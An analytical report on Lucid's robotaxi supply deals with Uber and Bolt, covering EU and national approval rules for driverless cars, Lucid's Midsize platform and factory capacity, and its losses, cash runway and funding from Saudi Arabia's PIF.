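Lucid's Uber and Bolt programmes differ most in what the customer has agreed to. Uber has signed vehicle production agreements with a minimum quantity guarantee, which obliges Uber and its fleet operators to buy the cars if Lucid meets the contracts' conditions. The details of the first Uber deal in the table come from O'Melveny and Lambert, and the larger total comes from Claims Journal's *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026).

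| | Bolt | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Reported memorandum of understanding; no order | Vehicle production agreements with a conditional purchase guarantee |
| Number of cars | At least 25,000 | At least 35,000 |
| Vehicle | Robotaxi on the Midsize platform | Gravity Plus and Midsize Plus |
| Driving system | Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack on Hyperion | Nuro Driver |
| Money | No payment or investment announced | $300 million investment in Lucid in the 2025 deal, with more promised in 2026 |
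| First activity | Data collection in Madrid in 2027 | Road tests since December 2025 |
| First service | No date; first vehicles in 2028 at the earliest, according to 财联社 | First quarter of 2027 in the Bay Area |
| Date for the full number | None | Six years for the first 20,000, as planned in 2025 |
| Owner of the cars | Bolt | Uber or its fleet partners |

The total of 60,000 cars therefore combines a conditional obligation with an ambition. Uber has also invested in Lucid and would lose some of that money if Lucid failed. Bolt has announced no investment and could probably leave the deal at little cost.

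The Uber and Bolt programmes may also operate in the same cities. *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe* (Ashraf, 2026) reported in May that Lucid, Uber and Nuro were preparing to enter Europe together, at a pace that would depend on approvals in each market. Nuro was opening a base near Munich at the time. Lucid would gain from selling to both companies, but Bolt may not like helping to develop a car whose maker also supplies Uber.

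### How the EU approves a driverless car

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a model in the European Union. It submits the design to the approval authority of one member state, and a technical service carries out or supervises the tests. If the car meets EU rules, the authority approves it, and the other member states must accept that approval. In the United States, carmakers instead certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and California's permits concern the testing and use of the driving system.

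Three EU laws matter most for a robotaxi. Regulation 2018/858 sets out the approval procedure for all cars. Regulation 2019/2144, on general vehicle safety, provides for "fully automated" vehicles, which move without driver supervision. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, contains the technical detail. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. A Bolt robotaxi that serves part of Madrid would belong to the first group.

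Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer must define where and in what conditions the car can drive itself, and explain how the system handles ordinary traffic, dangerous situations and its own faults. Assessors examine this explanation and how the company manages safety internally. They test the car on a track and on public roads, and check whether any simulations the manufacturer relies on match reality. After approval, the manufacturer must keep reporting how the cars perform and notify the authorities of serious events.

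The regulation also gives an indicative safety level of one death per ten million hours of operation. As with California's mileage requirement, road tests alone cannot prove this level of safety. One hundred test cars driving 12 hours a day accumulate 438,000 hours a year, so they would need almost 23 years to reach ten million. Even then, one death more or less would change the result greatly. An authority therefore has to rely mainly on the quality of the safety argument, the simulations and the audits.

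In Berlin, Nvidia introduced Halos SAFE, a framework that links simulation, tests on real computers, road tests and data from cars in service, so that a developer can trace each safety claim to its evidence. 凤凰网 reported that the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland is among its partners. The framework could make Lucid's application easier to assemble, but it doesn't grant approval.

European rules would probably give Lucid more responsibility than it has in California, where Nuro holds the permits. Under EU law, the manufacturer is responsible to the approval authority for every aspect of the approval. Lucid is the natural applicant because it builds the car, but it will depend on Nvidia and Bolt to document the software. The partners could also use a multi-stage approval, in which Lucid obtains approval for a base vehicle and another company takes responsibility for completing it. They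 have not announced which approach they will use. Lucid has stayed out of the driving software business, but as the approved manufacturer it would have to deal with the authorities over failures in code it did not write.

### The limit of 1,500 cars a year

Regulation 2018/858 has a separate procedure for cars made in small numbers, with a limit of 1,500 passenger cars per type per year across the EU. The 2022 rules allowed fully automated vehicles only through this small-series procedure, because the Commission wanted experience with small fleets before it allowed mass production.

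The limit applies to cars that enter the EU market in a given year. Bolt could not avoid it by spreading its fleet over several countries, because cars in Madrid, Berlin and Paris would all count toward the same 1,500. Any Midsize Plus cars of the same type that Uber brought to Europe would count too. Ordinary Midsize cars for private buyers would not, since Lucid can get normal approval for those in unlimited numbers.

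At 1,500 cars a year, one type needs almost 17 years to reach 25,000:

25,000 ÷ 1,500 = 16.7 years

If sales began in January 2028, Lucid would deliver the last of the 25,000 cars in the second half of 2044. By the end of 2035, the year of Bolt's larger target, it could have delivered 12,000, slightly less than half. To deliver them all by then, it would need to average 3,125 a year, more than twice the limit.

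Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every car stays in service until the last one arrives. If a robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year and lasts for 300,000 miles, it retires after six years. From the seventh year on, each year's 1,500 new cars would only replace the 1,500 that wear out, and the fleet would stop growing at 9,000. With one type under this limit, Bolt could eventually buy 25,000 Lucids but never have them all on the road at once.

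Lucid could apply for approval of more than one type. EU law distinguishes types of passenger car mainly by manufacturer and by the essential structure of the body, so a bigger battery or different seats would not make a new type. A Midsize SUV and a two-seater based on the Lunar concept would probably count as separate types. Two types would allow 3,000 cars a year and cut the 17 years to a little over eight, while three would allow 4,500 and cut it to five and a half. But each type needs its own development, tests and production tools, and Lucid is short of money. The limit is also why Bolt needs other carmakers. To put 100,000 vehicles into service between 2028 and 2035, it would need at least nine types, each selling 1,500 a year from the first year.

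Regulation 2018/858 also has a procedure for new technologies that do not fit existing rules. A national authority can grant a provisional approval, valid at first only in its own country, while the Commission decides whether to authorise it for the whole EU, with restrictions if it chooses. A carmaker might use this procedure to get a new kind of vehicle onto the road, but a fleet operator could not safely rely on an exemption when planning to buy 25,000 cars.

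### National routes in Germany, France and Spain

EU approval covers whether the car is fit for the road, but member states decide where driverless cars may operate and who may run a taxi service with them. The 2022 regulation does not require them to open any area to driverless cars. Bolt therefore needs permission in every country where it wants to operate, and often in every city, in addition to Lucid's EU approval for the car.

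Germany has the most complete national law of the three countries Bolt has named. Since 2021 it has allowed Level 4 vehicles in regular traffic within approved areas. The federal motor transport authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and the responsible state authority approves the operating area. The operator must also appoint a technical supervisor, who can remotely switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not drive and can oversee several cars, which is essential if the service is to cost less than one with drivers.

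France has had rules for automated road transport since September 2022. They apply to a complete service, including the vehicles, roadside equipment and control room, on a defined route or in a defined zone. The organiser must demonstrate that the whole system is safe, and independent bodies review the evidence before the service opens. This approach suits Bolt, which wants to control the software, depots and operations, but a safety demonstration for one part of Paris does not automatically cover Lyon.

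Spain began with a national testing programme, which its traffic authority, the DGT, set up in 2025. The programme lets developers move in stages from limited trials to something close to regular service. Permission to collect data in Madrid would be an early step in that process, still some way from permission to sell driverless rides.

National approval does not offer an easy way past the EU limit. Member states have their own small-series procedure, but it allows only 250 passenger cars per type per year in each country. Germany, France and Spain together would permit 750, half the EU figure. These routes are suitable for a first service in one city. Uber, Pony.ai and the Croatian company Verne began robotaxi rides in Zagreb in August 2026, as Claims Journal reported, which shows that a single-city service can work within the EU. Waymo is testing in Munich and plans to launch in Germany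 in late 2027.

Some of Bolt's markets are outside the EU, including Britain, where it has a large business. Britain passed its own Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and approves vehicles separately. Cars for London would not count toward the EU's limit of 1,500, but Lucid would need a second approval and would have to build the cars with right-hand-drive controls or no controls at all.

### Whether the limit still holds

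The limit applied to robotaxis at the start of 2026, but the Commission had already decided to relax it. In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the Commission promised to widen the rules for automated vehicles and allow approval in unlimited numbers, starting with automated parking. Robotaxis were to come later because driving among pedestrians is riskier than parking in a garage. It is not clear that the Commission has completed the change for robotaxis. The 17-year calculation is correct under the rules of early 2026, but it would no longer apply once an amendment for passenger services took effect.

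The United Nations has been working on the same problem through WP.29, its forum for vehicle regulations, which writes technical rules that the EU and many other countries use for type approval. In January 2026 one of the forum's working parties endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems, and the forum planned to vote on it in June. Common rules would let a manufacturer prepare one body of evidence for many countries, which would help a small company like Lucid more than a large one. To end the European limit, the EU also has to change its own approval law so that fully automated cars can use the normal procedure.

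Lucid and Bolt appear to know that they need such changes. They said in September that they would work with European regulators and also with policymakers, which matters because regulators can only apply existing rules. Villig also mentioned "European roads and regulation" together when he described the task.

If the first cars arrive in 2028, Bolt will probably want a few hundred for its first cities, well under the limit of 1,500 a year. The limit would constrain Bolt only once the service worked well enough to expand, perhaps in 2029 or 2030. However, it could cause trouble earlier, when Bolt has to sign a contract. A customer that may legally receive only 1,500 cars a year has little reason to commit to buying 25,000, and Lucid needs that commitment before it can safely invest in the capacity to build them.

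## The Midsize platform and Lucid's factory capacity

Lucid already has, or is building, far more factory space than Uber and Bolt would need, but it has not yet started series production of any model on its Midsize platform. That platform accounts for all 25,000 of Bolt's vehicles and 25,000 of the 35,000 for Uber. Only the other 10,000 for Uber, the Gravity Plus cars, come from a model Lucid builds today.

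### Three models and a cheaper drive unit

A platform is the set of parts that several models share, such as the floor, battery, motors and electronics. Lucid plans three models on the Midsize platform and named two of them, the Cosmos and the Earth, in March 2026, according to GearCrushers. The Cosmos comes first and is a crossover, a family car shaped like an SUV. Motor1's *Lucid Delays Its Tesla Model Y Rival* describes it as a competitor to the Model Y. Carscoops (2026) likens it to the Rivian R2 and calls it make or break for Lucid.

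A price under $50,000 is nearly 40% below the cheapest Gravity's. Lucid's costs per car have to fall by more than that, because it spends more on producing its cars than customers pay for them. Some of the saving should come from the drive unit, which combines the motor, the gearbox and the inverter that turns the battery's direct current into alternating current. According to Lucid's annual report for 2025, the unit in the Air and the Gravity weighs 74 kg and produces up to 670 horsepower, which is more than a family crossover or a taxi needs. Lucid designed the new unit, called Atlas, to have fewer components, cost less and waste less energy.

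The battery should be smaller too, though probably not as small as the 55 kilowatt-hours that the Lunar concept would need for 300 miles. The Air Pure, Lucid's most efficient car, gets 5 miles per kilowatt-hour and would need 60 kilowatt-hours to go that far. A crossover is taller than a sedan, so it will probably use more energy. At 4.5 miles per kilowatt-hour, it would need about 67 kilowatt-hours.

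Lucid also wants to make the battery simpler to assemble. It already moulds each battery module in one piece, with the plastic formed around the metal bars that carry current. It is preparing a more advanced version for the Midsize cars.

The early signs on cost are good, but they come from Lucid. In late 2025, Winterhoff said suppliers were quoting prices for Midsize parts below the company's internal targets (Stocktwits, *Lucid Says Next-Gen EVs To Be Cheaper To Build*). In May 2026, management still described the parts bill as favourable (MarketBeat, 2026). A parts bill excludes labour, factory costs and warranty repairs. Suppliers usually base their quotes on the volume a carmaker promises, so these prices may not hold if the launch is slow.

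### The delay of the Cosmos

Until the summer of 2026, Lucid planned to start building the Cosmos late that year. On 4 August Napoli postponed the start to 2027, but press accounts differ on the length of the delay. The Next Web's *We launched products before they were ready* put the new date in the second half of 2027, almost a year later than planned. Carscoops reported that the Saudi factory would not be ready for the car until then. But Levin's *Lucid Delays Cosmos EV To 2027 As Part Of Turnaround Plan* reported that production would begin in early 2027 and ramp up in the second half.

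The accounts are consistent if the earlier date refers to the first cars off the line and the later one to meaningful volume. Lucid's second-quarter report gives only the later date, for the ramp-up. That is the one that matters to Uber and Bolt, because carmakers use many of their first cars for testing, training and showrooms.

The delay also reduces Lucid's output by less than "almost a full year" suggests, because the old plan had a slow start too. According to Particle.news, an automated news digest, Boussaid had expected a relatively slow ramp in 2027 and fuller use of the factory only in 2028.

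Napoli's main reason for the delay was quality. He admitted that Lucid had launched earlier products before they were ready. Levin notes that both the Air and the Gravity have had faults, particularly software bugs. Napoli said the Midsize car would launch only when it met every process and quality requirement. The factory was also unfinished, and Lucid was still testing prototypes and building its supply chain. Jalopnik's *Lucid's Cosmos Delayed Until Next Year* adds that the timing depends partly on suppliers setting up near the Saudi plant, which Lucid can encourage but not control.

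The decision is reasonable for a company that also wants to sell to fleets. A software bug hurts a fleet operator more than a private owner because it affects every car the operator bought, and each one earns nothing while it waits for a repair.

In August, Lucid (2026) reported that prototypes and Atlas units were going through durability tests, crash certification and cold-weather tests in New Zealand. Before production can start, Lucid still has to build more prototypes and a series of cars to check the quality of the production process. It also has to obtain regulatory approval and validate the manufacturing equipment. In November the company still planned a launch in the second half of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026).

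### What the two plants can build

The Arizona plant, AMP-1, has had the equipment to build 90,000 cars a year since 2024. It makes the Air and the Gravity, including their batteries and drive units.

AMP-2 in Saudi Arabia can currently assemble 5,000 cars a year from kits. This adds nothing to Lucid's total capacity, because AMP-1 builds the cars first and ships them partly dismantled. Lucid is now adding a full factory at AMP-2 that could build 150,000 cars a year, and intends to use it for the Midsize platform. Once both plants are complete, Lucid could build 240,000 cars a year.

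The Saudi factory is well past the planning stage. The book value of Lucid's long-term assets in the country, mostly the plant, rose from $659 million to $899 million in the first half of 2026. But the factory will not make all its own parts at first. Lucid's annual report lists stamping, body, paint and final assembly for the finished plant, and "eventually" the production of drive units and batteries. The first Cosmos cars may therefore depend on parts from Arizona, where Lucid makes its complete powertrains today.

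Lucid has another reason to fill AMP-2. Saudi Arabia's investment ministry is supporting the plant's construction and may suspend further support if the plant does not reach its agreed scope within 55 months of the start of construction. Lucid broke ground in 2022, so if the 55 months count from then, the deadline falls between August 2026 and July 2027, before the Midsize ramp-up or just as it begins. The ministry can also require Lucid to hand over the plant, at market value less part of the support, if Lucid leaves it largely unused for a long time. The Saudi state is unlikely to enforce these terms harshly against a carmaker that its wealth fund controls, but they do discourage Lucid from moving Midsize production to its half-empty plant in Arizona.

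The Gravity robotaxis also need Nuro's equipment, which Lucid adds to the finished car. By August, Lucid had begun delivering Nuro "production-validation" Gravitys, which are used to test the manufacturing process as well as the design. Lucid does not appear to have published how many cars a year it can equip this way, so the 90,000 figure may overstate its capacity for finished robotaxis. The required volume is modest, though, at an average of 1,670 Gravity Plus cars a year, or about 32 a week.

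It is less clear whether Lucid will install the Midsize Plus's equipment in Saudi Arabia or closer to the customer. Either way, a Midsize Plus for San Francisco would probably start as a Saudi-built car, and Lucid or Uber would have to pay for shipping and any American tariff.

### Output, unsold cars and the abandoned forecast

Lucid uses only a small part of its capacity. The table compares its output with the 90,000 cars a year, or 22,500 a quarter, that AMP-1 can build. The 2026 figures come from Lambert (2026), *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%*. The 2025 deliveries are from Lucid (2026), and the 2025 production figures are from EVMagz.

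| Period | Built | Delivered | Built minus delivered | Output as a share of Arizona capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 17,840 | 15,841 | +1,999 | 20% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5,500 | 3,093 | +2,407 | 24% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4,774 | 3,953 | +821 | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2,954 | 3,806 | −852 | 13% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 13,228 | 10,852 | +2,376 | 20% |

Lucid's production figures for 2025 and 2026 are not quite comparable, because in 2025 it reported kits for Saudi Arabia separately from its other production, while in 2026 it counts every car that leaves Arizona. Third-quarter production fell 24% from a year earlier in the published figures, but Lambert calculates that it fell about 40% on a consistent basis.

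The surplus began in the last quarter of 2025, when Lucid built 8,412 cars and delivered 5,345, as EVMagz reported. Lucid later removed 538 cars from its 2025 production because they had not passed final checks. Excluding those, it built about 5,750 more cars than it delivered between October 2025 and June 2026, equal to nearly four and a half months of sales at the recent pace. Some of these extra cars were in transit, on display or waiting for assembly in Saudi Arabia, and any carmaker needs some stock. But the surplus was expensive. In the first half of 2026, Lucid took $538 million in charges on inventory that was worth less than it had cost.

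Part of the build-up came from a supplier's problem with the Gravity's second-row seats, which stopped deliveries of the model for 29 days early in 2026. If every car Lucid delivered that quarter had been a Gravity, delivered at an even pace over the other 61 days, the stoppage would have prevented about 1,470 deliveries, well short of the quarter's surplus of 2,407. The true number is lower, because some of the cars were Airs. Lucid was also building more cars than it could sell. Over the first nine months of 2026, production rose by nearly 33% from a year earlier but deliveries by only 3%, according to Dnistran.

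Napoli responded by cutting production. Along with the June shift cut, Lucid laid off 18% of its staff, and in the third quarter it delivered more cars than it built for the first time in 2026. At that quarter's rate, Lucid would need well over a year to clear the rest of the surplus. Poor record-keeping may have made the surplus harder to clear. In *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were*, Dent (2026) reported this as an explanation for the weak quarter. Lucid will have to track its cars better as a supplier to taxi fleets, since these customers plan depots and launch dates around deliveries.

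The cuts also ended Lucid's production forecast. In February 2026 the company expected to build 25,000 to 27,000 cars during the year. It suspended that guidance in May, pending Napoli's review, and gave no new range in August, saying only that it expected to build fewer cars in each of the third and fourth quarters than the 4,774 it built in the second. Lucid had built 13,228 cars by the end of September, so its 2026 total should be below about 18,000. That would be roughly level with 2025 and at least 28% below the bottom of the original range. InsideEVs reported that Lucid had also missed its first 2025 target of 20,000 cars.

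### How many robotaxis Lucid would have to build each year

The table below shows the average rates if all the cars now under discussion are spread over the six years planned for Uber's first 20,000 robotaxis. Bolt has set no schedule, so its row is only an illustration.

| Programme | Cars | Average per year over six years | Likely plant | Share of the plant's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity Plus for Uber | 10,000 | 1,670 | AMP-1 | 1.9% |
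| Midsize Plus for Uber | 25,000 | 4,170 | AMP-2 | 2.8% |
| Midsize robotaxi for Bolt | 25,000 | 4,170 | AMP-2 | 2.8% |
| All three | 60,000 | 10,000 | Both | 4.2% |

Ten thousand cars a year would take up about 4% of the capacity of Lucid's two finished plants, but that volume equals 63% of the company's 2025 deliveries. It is also 85% of what Lucid would build in a year at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

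Fleet deliveries would rise over time, since operators start with a few cars and add more as each city opens. If Lucid delivered the 50,000 Midsize robotaxis over six years, with deliveries rising by the same amount each year to six times the first year's number, it would build about 2,400 in the first year and 14,300 in the last. Even that peak is less than a tenth of AMP-2's planned capacity. If the EU's small-series limit still applies, it would restrict Bolt's share long before factory capacity did.

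### Space, demand and the launch

Factory space isn't limiting Lucid's production. In the last quarter of 2025, the Arizona plant built cars at nearly three times its pace in the third quarter of 2026, although the earlier figure may include cars mostly built before that quarter and finished in Saudi Arabia. If the figure of 90,000 cars a year assumes two shifts, one shift could build about 45,000. Lucid could therefore add 1,670 Gravity Plus cars to its current production without restoring the second shift.

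Lucid's current problem in Arizona is weak demand, and Uber's order helps only a little. The Gravity Plus would add about 11% to Lucid's 2025 deliveries and leave most of the plant idle.

Demand will matter even more once the line at AMP-2 is running. Besides the robotaxis, Lucid has an agreement with the Saudi government for at least 50,000 cars over ten years, an average of 5,000 a year, though the government can lower the minimum if Lucid refuses an order or delivers more than six months late. If all of these were Midsize cars, they and 8,340 robotaxis a year would use 9% of the factory's capacity. To reach half, Lucid would have to sell about 62,000 more Midsize cars a year, nearly all of them to private buyers. That is almost four times its total deliveries in 2025.

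The robotaxi plan therefore depends on private sales of the Cosmos and its sister models. Those sales have to cover most of the plant's fixed costs. If private demand is too weak for that, Lucid may have to stop making Midsize cars and would then lose its fleet business too, even if the robotaxis worked well.

But the nearer obstacle is the launch, which is unusually hard because Lucid is introducing a new model and a new drive unit in a plant that has only assembled kits. Lucid also lists the fighting in the Gulf region among its risks, because it could disrupt construction or shipping.

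The Gravity is the best guide to how long the Cosmos might take to reach volume production. Lucid began building the Gravity in December 2024, in a factory that had already been making the Air for three years. In August 2025 Winterhoff conceded that production was still not where the company wanted it, and output rose sharply only in the last quarter of that year. On the same schedule, a Cosmos that entered production in early 2027 would reach volume around the start of 2028. Napoli expects the first Midsize robotaxis in 2028 at the earliest.

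## Lucid's finances and what robotaxi sales could add

At ordinary showroom prices, Uber's 35,000 robotaxis would bring Lucid about $345 million a year. Lucid took in slightly more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and used $1.04 billion of cash that quarter. Robotaxi sales therefore cannot cover the company's losses in the next few years. Lucid first has to find the money to reach volume production of the robotaxis, and then build each one for less than Uber pays.

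### Results for the first nine months of 2026

The second-quarter figures below come from Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 4 August, a report that listed American companies file about important events. The first-quarter figures are Lucid's half-year figures minus its second-quarter figures. Third-quarter revenue, gross loss and cash use come from Arab News' *Lucid secures access to additional $1.75bn in PIF financing* (2026).

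| $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 282 | 405 | 350 | 1,038 |
| Gross loss | 312 | 427 | 258 | 997 |
| Gross margin | −110% | −105% | −74% | −96% |
| Operating loss | 989 | 1,082 | about 950 (estimate) | about 3,020 |
| Cash used | 1,439 | 1,476 | 1,040 | 3,955 |

The gross loss is the cost of producing the cars minus revenue. The operating loss also includes spending on research, sales and administration. Cash used is how much more Lucid spent on running the business and on factories and equipment than it took in.

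The third-quarter operating loss is an estimate based on the adjusted loss per share. 24/7 Wall St. put the adjusted loss, which excludes stock-based pay and some other items, at $2.30 a share, or about $910 million on 394 million shares. In each of the first two quarters, the operating loss was between $20 million and $64 million larger than the adjusted loss.

Over the nine months, Lucid spent nearly two dollars producing cars for every dollar of revenue. Results improved in the third quarter, when the gross loss per delivered car fell from about $108,000 to $68,000 and revenue rose 4% from a year earlier, although Lucid delivered fewer cars. Arab News reported that the American market for battery-electric cars shrank by 41% over the same period.

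Part of the improvement may come from accounting. In the second quarter, Lucid took a $299 million write-down on its inventory and on parts it had committed to buy. That was 70% of the quarter's gross loss. When Lucid sells a car it has already written down, it records a smaller loss on the sale. Lucid was selling off its stock in the third quarter, so some of the losses on those sales had probably been recorded earlier. A few quarters in which production and deliveries roughly match would better show what a Lucid costs to build.

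Lucid's liquidity, meaning cash and investments plus credit it can still draw, has fallen faster than its results alone suggest. Lucid's November *Form 8-K* (2025) reported liquidity of $4.2 billion at the end of September 2025. A year later it was about $2 billion, according to *لوسيد" تخفض استهلاكها النقدي 30 % وتزيد سيولتها 1.75 مليار دولار* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, even though investors and PIF provided about $2.8 billion in new capital and credit in between.

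### The $1.4 billion plan

Lucid divided Napoli's plan to save $1.4 billion of cash in 2026 into three parts:

| Source of the saving | Amount in 2026 | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller inventory | $600–800 million | No, Lucid can sell off surplus stock only once |
| Lower capital spending | About $500 million | Only if Lucid cancels projects and does not just postpone them |
| Lower operating expenses | About $200 million | Mostly yes |

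The operating savings include those from the June job cuts, which Lucid expects to total $158 million over a full year. By the end of September the company had achieved $800 million of the $1.4 billion, according to Arab News, leaving $600 million for the last quarter.

The plan suits a company that needs cash quickly. Lucid put $269 million into additional inventory in the second quarter, and ending that build-up would account for more than 60% of the $436 million fall in cash use between the second and third quarters. But most of the plan releases money that Lucid had tied up or would have spent on equipment, which does little to reduce the loss on each car. The lasting part is worth around $200 million a year, while Lucid's operating loss was about $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026.

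### The April raise

Lucid raised $1.05 billion in April 2026, with $550 million from PIF, $200 million from Uber and $300 million from a public share offering. The terms for PIF and Uber are in Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 14 April.

PIF's affiliate Ayar bought convertible preferred stock. Preferred stock ranks ahead of ordinary shares if the company is wound up, and "convertible" means that the holder can exchange it for ordinary shares. This stock earns 9% a year, which Lucid adds to PIF's claim every quarter and does not pay in cash. The original $550 million grows to about $718 million after three years and $858 million after five:

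$550 million × 1.0225²⁰ = $858 million

The arrangement saves Lucid cash now at the expense of its ordinary shareholders later. PIF can convert into ordinary shares at $10.82 each, 30% more than Uber paid for its ordinary shares in the same raise. Lucid's shares traded at about $3.46 in early November, so PIF has no financial reason to convert. If Lucid were wound up, PIF would be entitled to the larger of a guaranteed minimum, based on its growing claim, and the value of the shares it would have received by converting. Lucid can force a conversion only after three years, and only if its share price has been at least twice the conversion price, or about $21.60, on 20 out of 30 trading days. Even then, Lucid must make up any shortfall against the guaranteed minimum.

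PIF also holds two older series of preferred stock. At the end of June, its claims on all three series totaled $3.07 billion, more than twice the market value of Lucid's ordinary shares in October and early November. The claims on the two older series grew by $203 million in the first half of 2026 without further investment from PIF. In a liquidation, Lucid would have to pay its lenders and then these claims before ordinary shareholders received anything.

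Uber and the public investors bought ordinary shares, which Lucid does not have to repay or pay interest on, but the new shares diluted existing shareholders' stakes. Lucid had 327 million shares outstanding at the end of 2025 and 394 million by the end of June, mainly because of the April sales. An investor who owned 1% of the ordinary shares in December and bought no more owned 0.83% six months later.

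That was cheap compared with a share sale now. At $3.46 a share, Lucid would have to issue about 289 million new shares to raise $1 billion, increasing its share count by 73%, and an offering of that size would almost certainly lower the price. Lucid can no longer realistically finance more than a small part of its needs by selling ordinary shares.

### PIF's growing loan

Most of Lucid's new money since April has come from a delayed-draw term loan, which PIF agreed to in advance and Lucid draws in parts. Lucid and Ayar signed it in August 2024 for $750 million and have enlarged it three times. The draw figures come from Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 28 August, and the last row assumes no draws since then.

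| Date | Change | Size of the loan | Owed | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Loan agreed | $0.75 billion | 0 | $0.75 billion |
| 4 November 2025 | Increased by $1.23 billion | $2.0 billion | 0 | $2.0 billion |
| 1 April 2026 | Lucid draws $500 million | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 14 April 2026 | Increased by $500 million | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
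| July 2026 | Lucid draws $800 million | $2.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 24 August 2026 | Lucid draws $400 million | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| November 2026 | Increased by $1.75 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.5 billion |

Lucid did not draw on the loan for more than a year and a half, then drew over two-thirds of it in five months. It drew a total of $1.2 billion in July and August, more than all the cash it used in the third quarter.

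The loan does not dilute shareholders, but Lucid has to pay interest on it and repay the principal by 4 August 2029. It also pays 0.5% a year on the part it has not drawn. Lucid's accounts show that its interest costs to related parties (companies and bodies connected with its owners) rose by $12 million between the first and second quarters, when it had just drawn its first $500 million. If the whole increase came from that draw, the interest rate is a little under 10% a year. The $1.7 billion that Lucid owed in August would then cost about $165 million a year, and the full $4.2 billion about $400 million. The $400 million is more than the revenue Uber's robotaxis would bring in, even before subtracting the cost of making them.

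PIF has loosened the terms while lending more. The April amendment removed requirements that Lucid keep a minimum amount of liquidity and use up a separate bank credit line first. Without those changes, Lucid might have lost access to the loan just when it needed it. The loan is also unsecured, so it gives PIF no claim on particular factories or patents. This helps Lucid's other lenders somewhat, but ordinary shareholders still rank behind all lenders. Shareholders' equity, the value of the company's assets after subtracting its debts and the preferred stock, fell from $717 million at the end of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion at the end of September.

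### How far Lucid depends on PIF

PIF supplied $2.25 billion, or 82%, of the roughly $2.75 billion that Lucid raised or drew through the April deals and the loan. The undrawn loan from PIF makes up about two-thirds of the $3.75 billion in liquidity that Lucid reported in November. Without PIF, Lucid would have had to make far deeper cuts or seek protection from creditors during 2026.

PIF's connection to Lucid goes beyond financing. Lucid's chairman, Turqi Alnowaiser, signed the November 2025 loan increase on behalf of Ayar, the lender. Ayar has a separate vote on any new preferred stock that would rank equal to or above its April shares, so an outside investor could not easily get better terms than PIF. Related parties provided 24% of Lucid's second-quarter revenue and owed it $187 million at the end of June, 84% of the total customers owed. The related-party buyer is most likely the Saudi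 government, which has its own agreement to buy Lucid's cars.

PIF has good reasons to keep funding Lucid. Stopping would endanger the $9 billion it has already invested and a nearly finished car factory in its own country. It has also increased the loan each time Lucid ran low. But it has no published obligation to lend beyond the present limit, and as the only realistic source of money, it can largely set the price of any new loan. Lucid could therefore survive without giving ordinary shareholders a good return, because PIF could keep the factories running for years while its own claims absorbed whatever value they created.

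The $200 million Uber invested in April would have covered less than three weeks of Lucid's cash use in the third quarter. The investment shows other investors that Lucid has a serious customer, but Uber has not taken responsibility for financing the company.

### The runway and the robotaxi dates

The figure of $3.75 billion is "pro forma", meaning that Lucid calculated its liquidity at the end of September as if the November loan increase had already been in place. Vimal (2026), in *Lucid expands PIF credit facility by $1.75bn, lifting liquidity to $3.75bn*, reported that this should keep the company running into the fourth quarter of 2027. The date falls at an awkward point in Lucid's schedule:

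| Date | What Lucid expects |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Opening of the Saudi factory; production date for the Midsize platform; a medium-term plan with financial targets |
| First quarter of 2027 | First paid Gravity robotaxi rides in the Bay Area |
| Second half of 2027 | Launch of the Cosmos |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Present liquidity runs out |
| Late 2028 | Start of production of the Midsize Plus for Uber |
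| August 2029 | Repayment of PIF's loan |
| 2030 and 2031 | Repayment of convertible notes |

Even the first part of this schedule requires further savings. At the third-quarter rate of $1.04 billion, the money would last 3.6 quarters, until late August 2027. To reach the start of October, Lucid has to limit its cash use to an average of about $940 million a quarter, and to reach the end of December, $750 million. These figures also assume that Lucid can spend all its cash, but a carmaker has to keep some to pay wages and suppliers.

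Those savings would have to come while Lucid prepares its most important launch. A new model uses cash before it brings any in, because Lucid has to buy parts and build cars before it can sell them. Lucid put $586 million into inventory in the first half of 2025, when it was raising production of the Gravity. Each Cosmos is cheaper than a Gravity, but Lucid wants to build many more of them.

Lucid's current money will run out about a year before it starts building the Midsize Plus. To cover that year, it needs $2 billion if it uses $500 million a quarter, $3 billion if it uses $750 million, and nearly $4.2 billion at the third-quarter rate. Good Cosmos sales would reduce that amount, while a slow launch would increase it and delay the robotaxi. Lucid then has to repay or renegotiate up to $4.2 billion of PIF's loan within about nine months of starting Midsize Plus production, when it will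 have received very little from those cars.

PIF will probably have to fill most of this gap, either by lending more and extending the loan or by converting part of it into shares. Lucid would no longer owe interest on the converted part, but a conversion near the current share price would leave other shareholders with a much smaller stake. A large customer could also pay for cars in advance, but neither Uber nor Bolt has announced that it will.

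### What Uber's cars would bring in

Lucid has blacked out the prices in the public copies of its Uber contracts, so any estimate needs a stand-in. The simplest is the starting price for private buyers, $81,750 for the Gravity and about $50,000 for a Midsize car:

10,000 Gravity Plus × $81,750 = $817.5 million

25,000 Midsize Plus × $50,000 = $1,250 million

Total = $2,067.5 million

Spread over six years, that is $345 million a year. It would increase Lucid's revenue by about 25% from its third-quarter pace of $1.4 billion a year.

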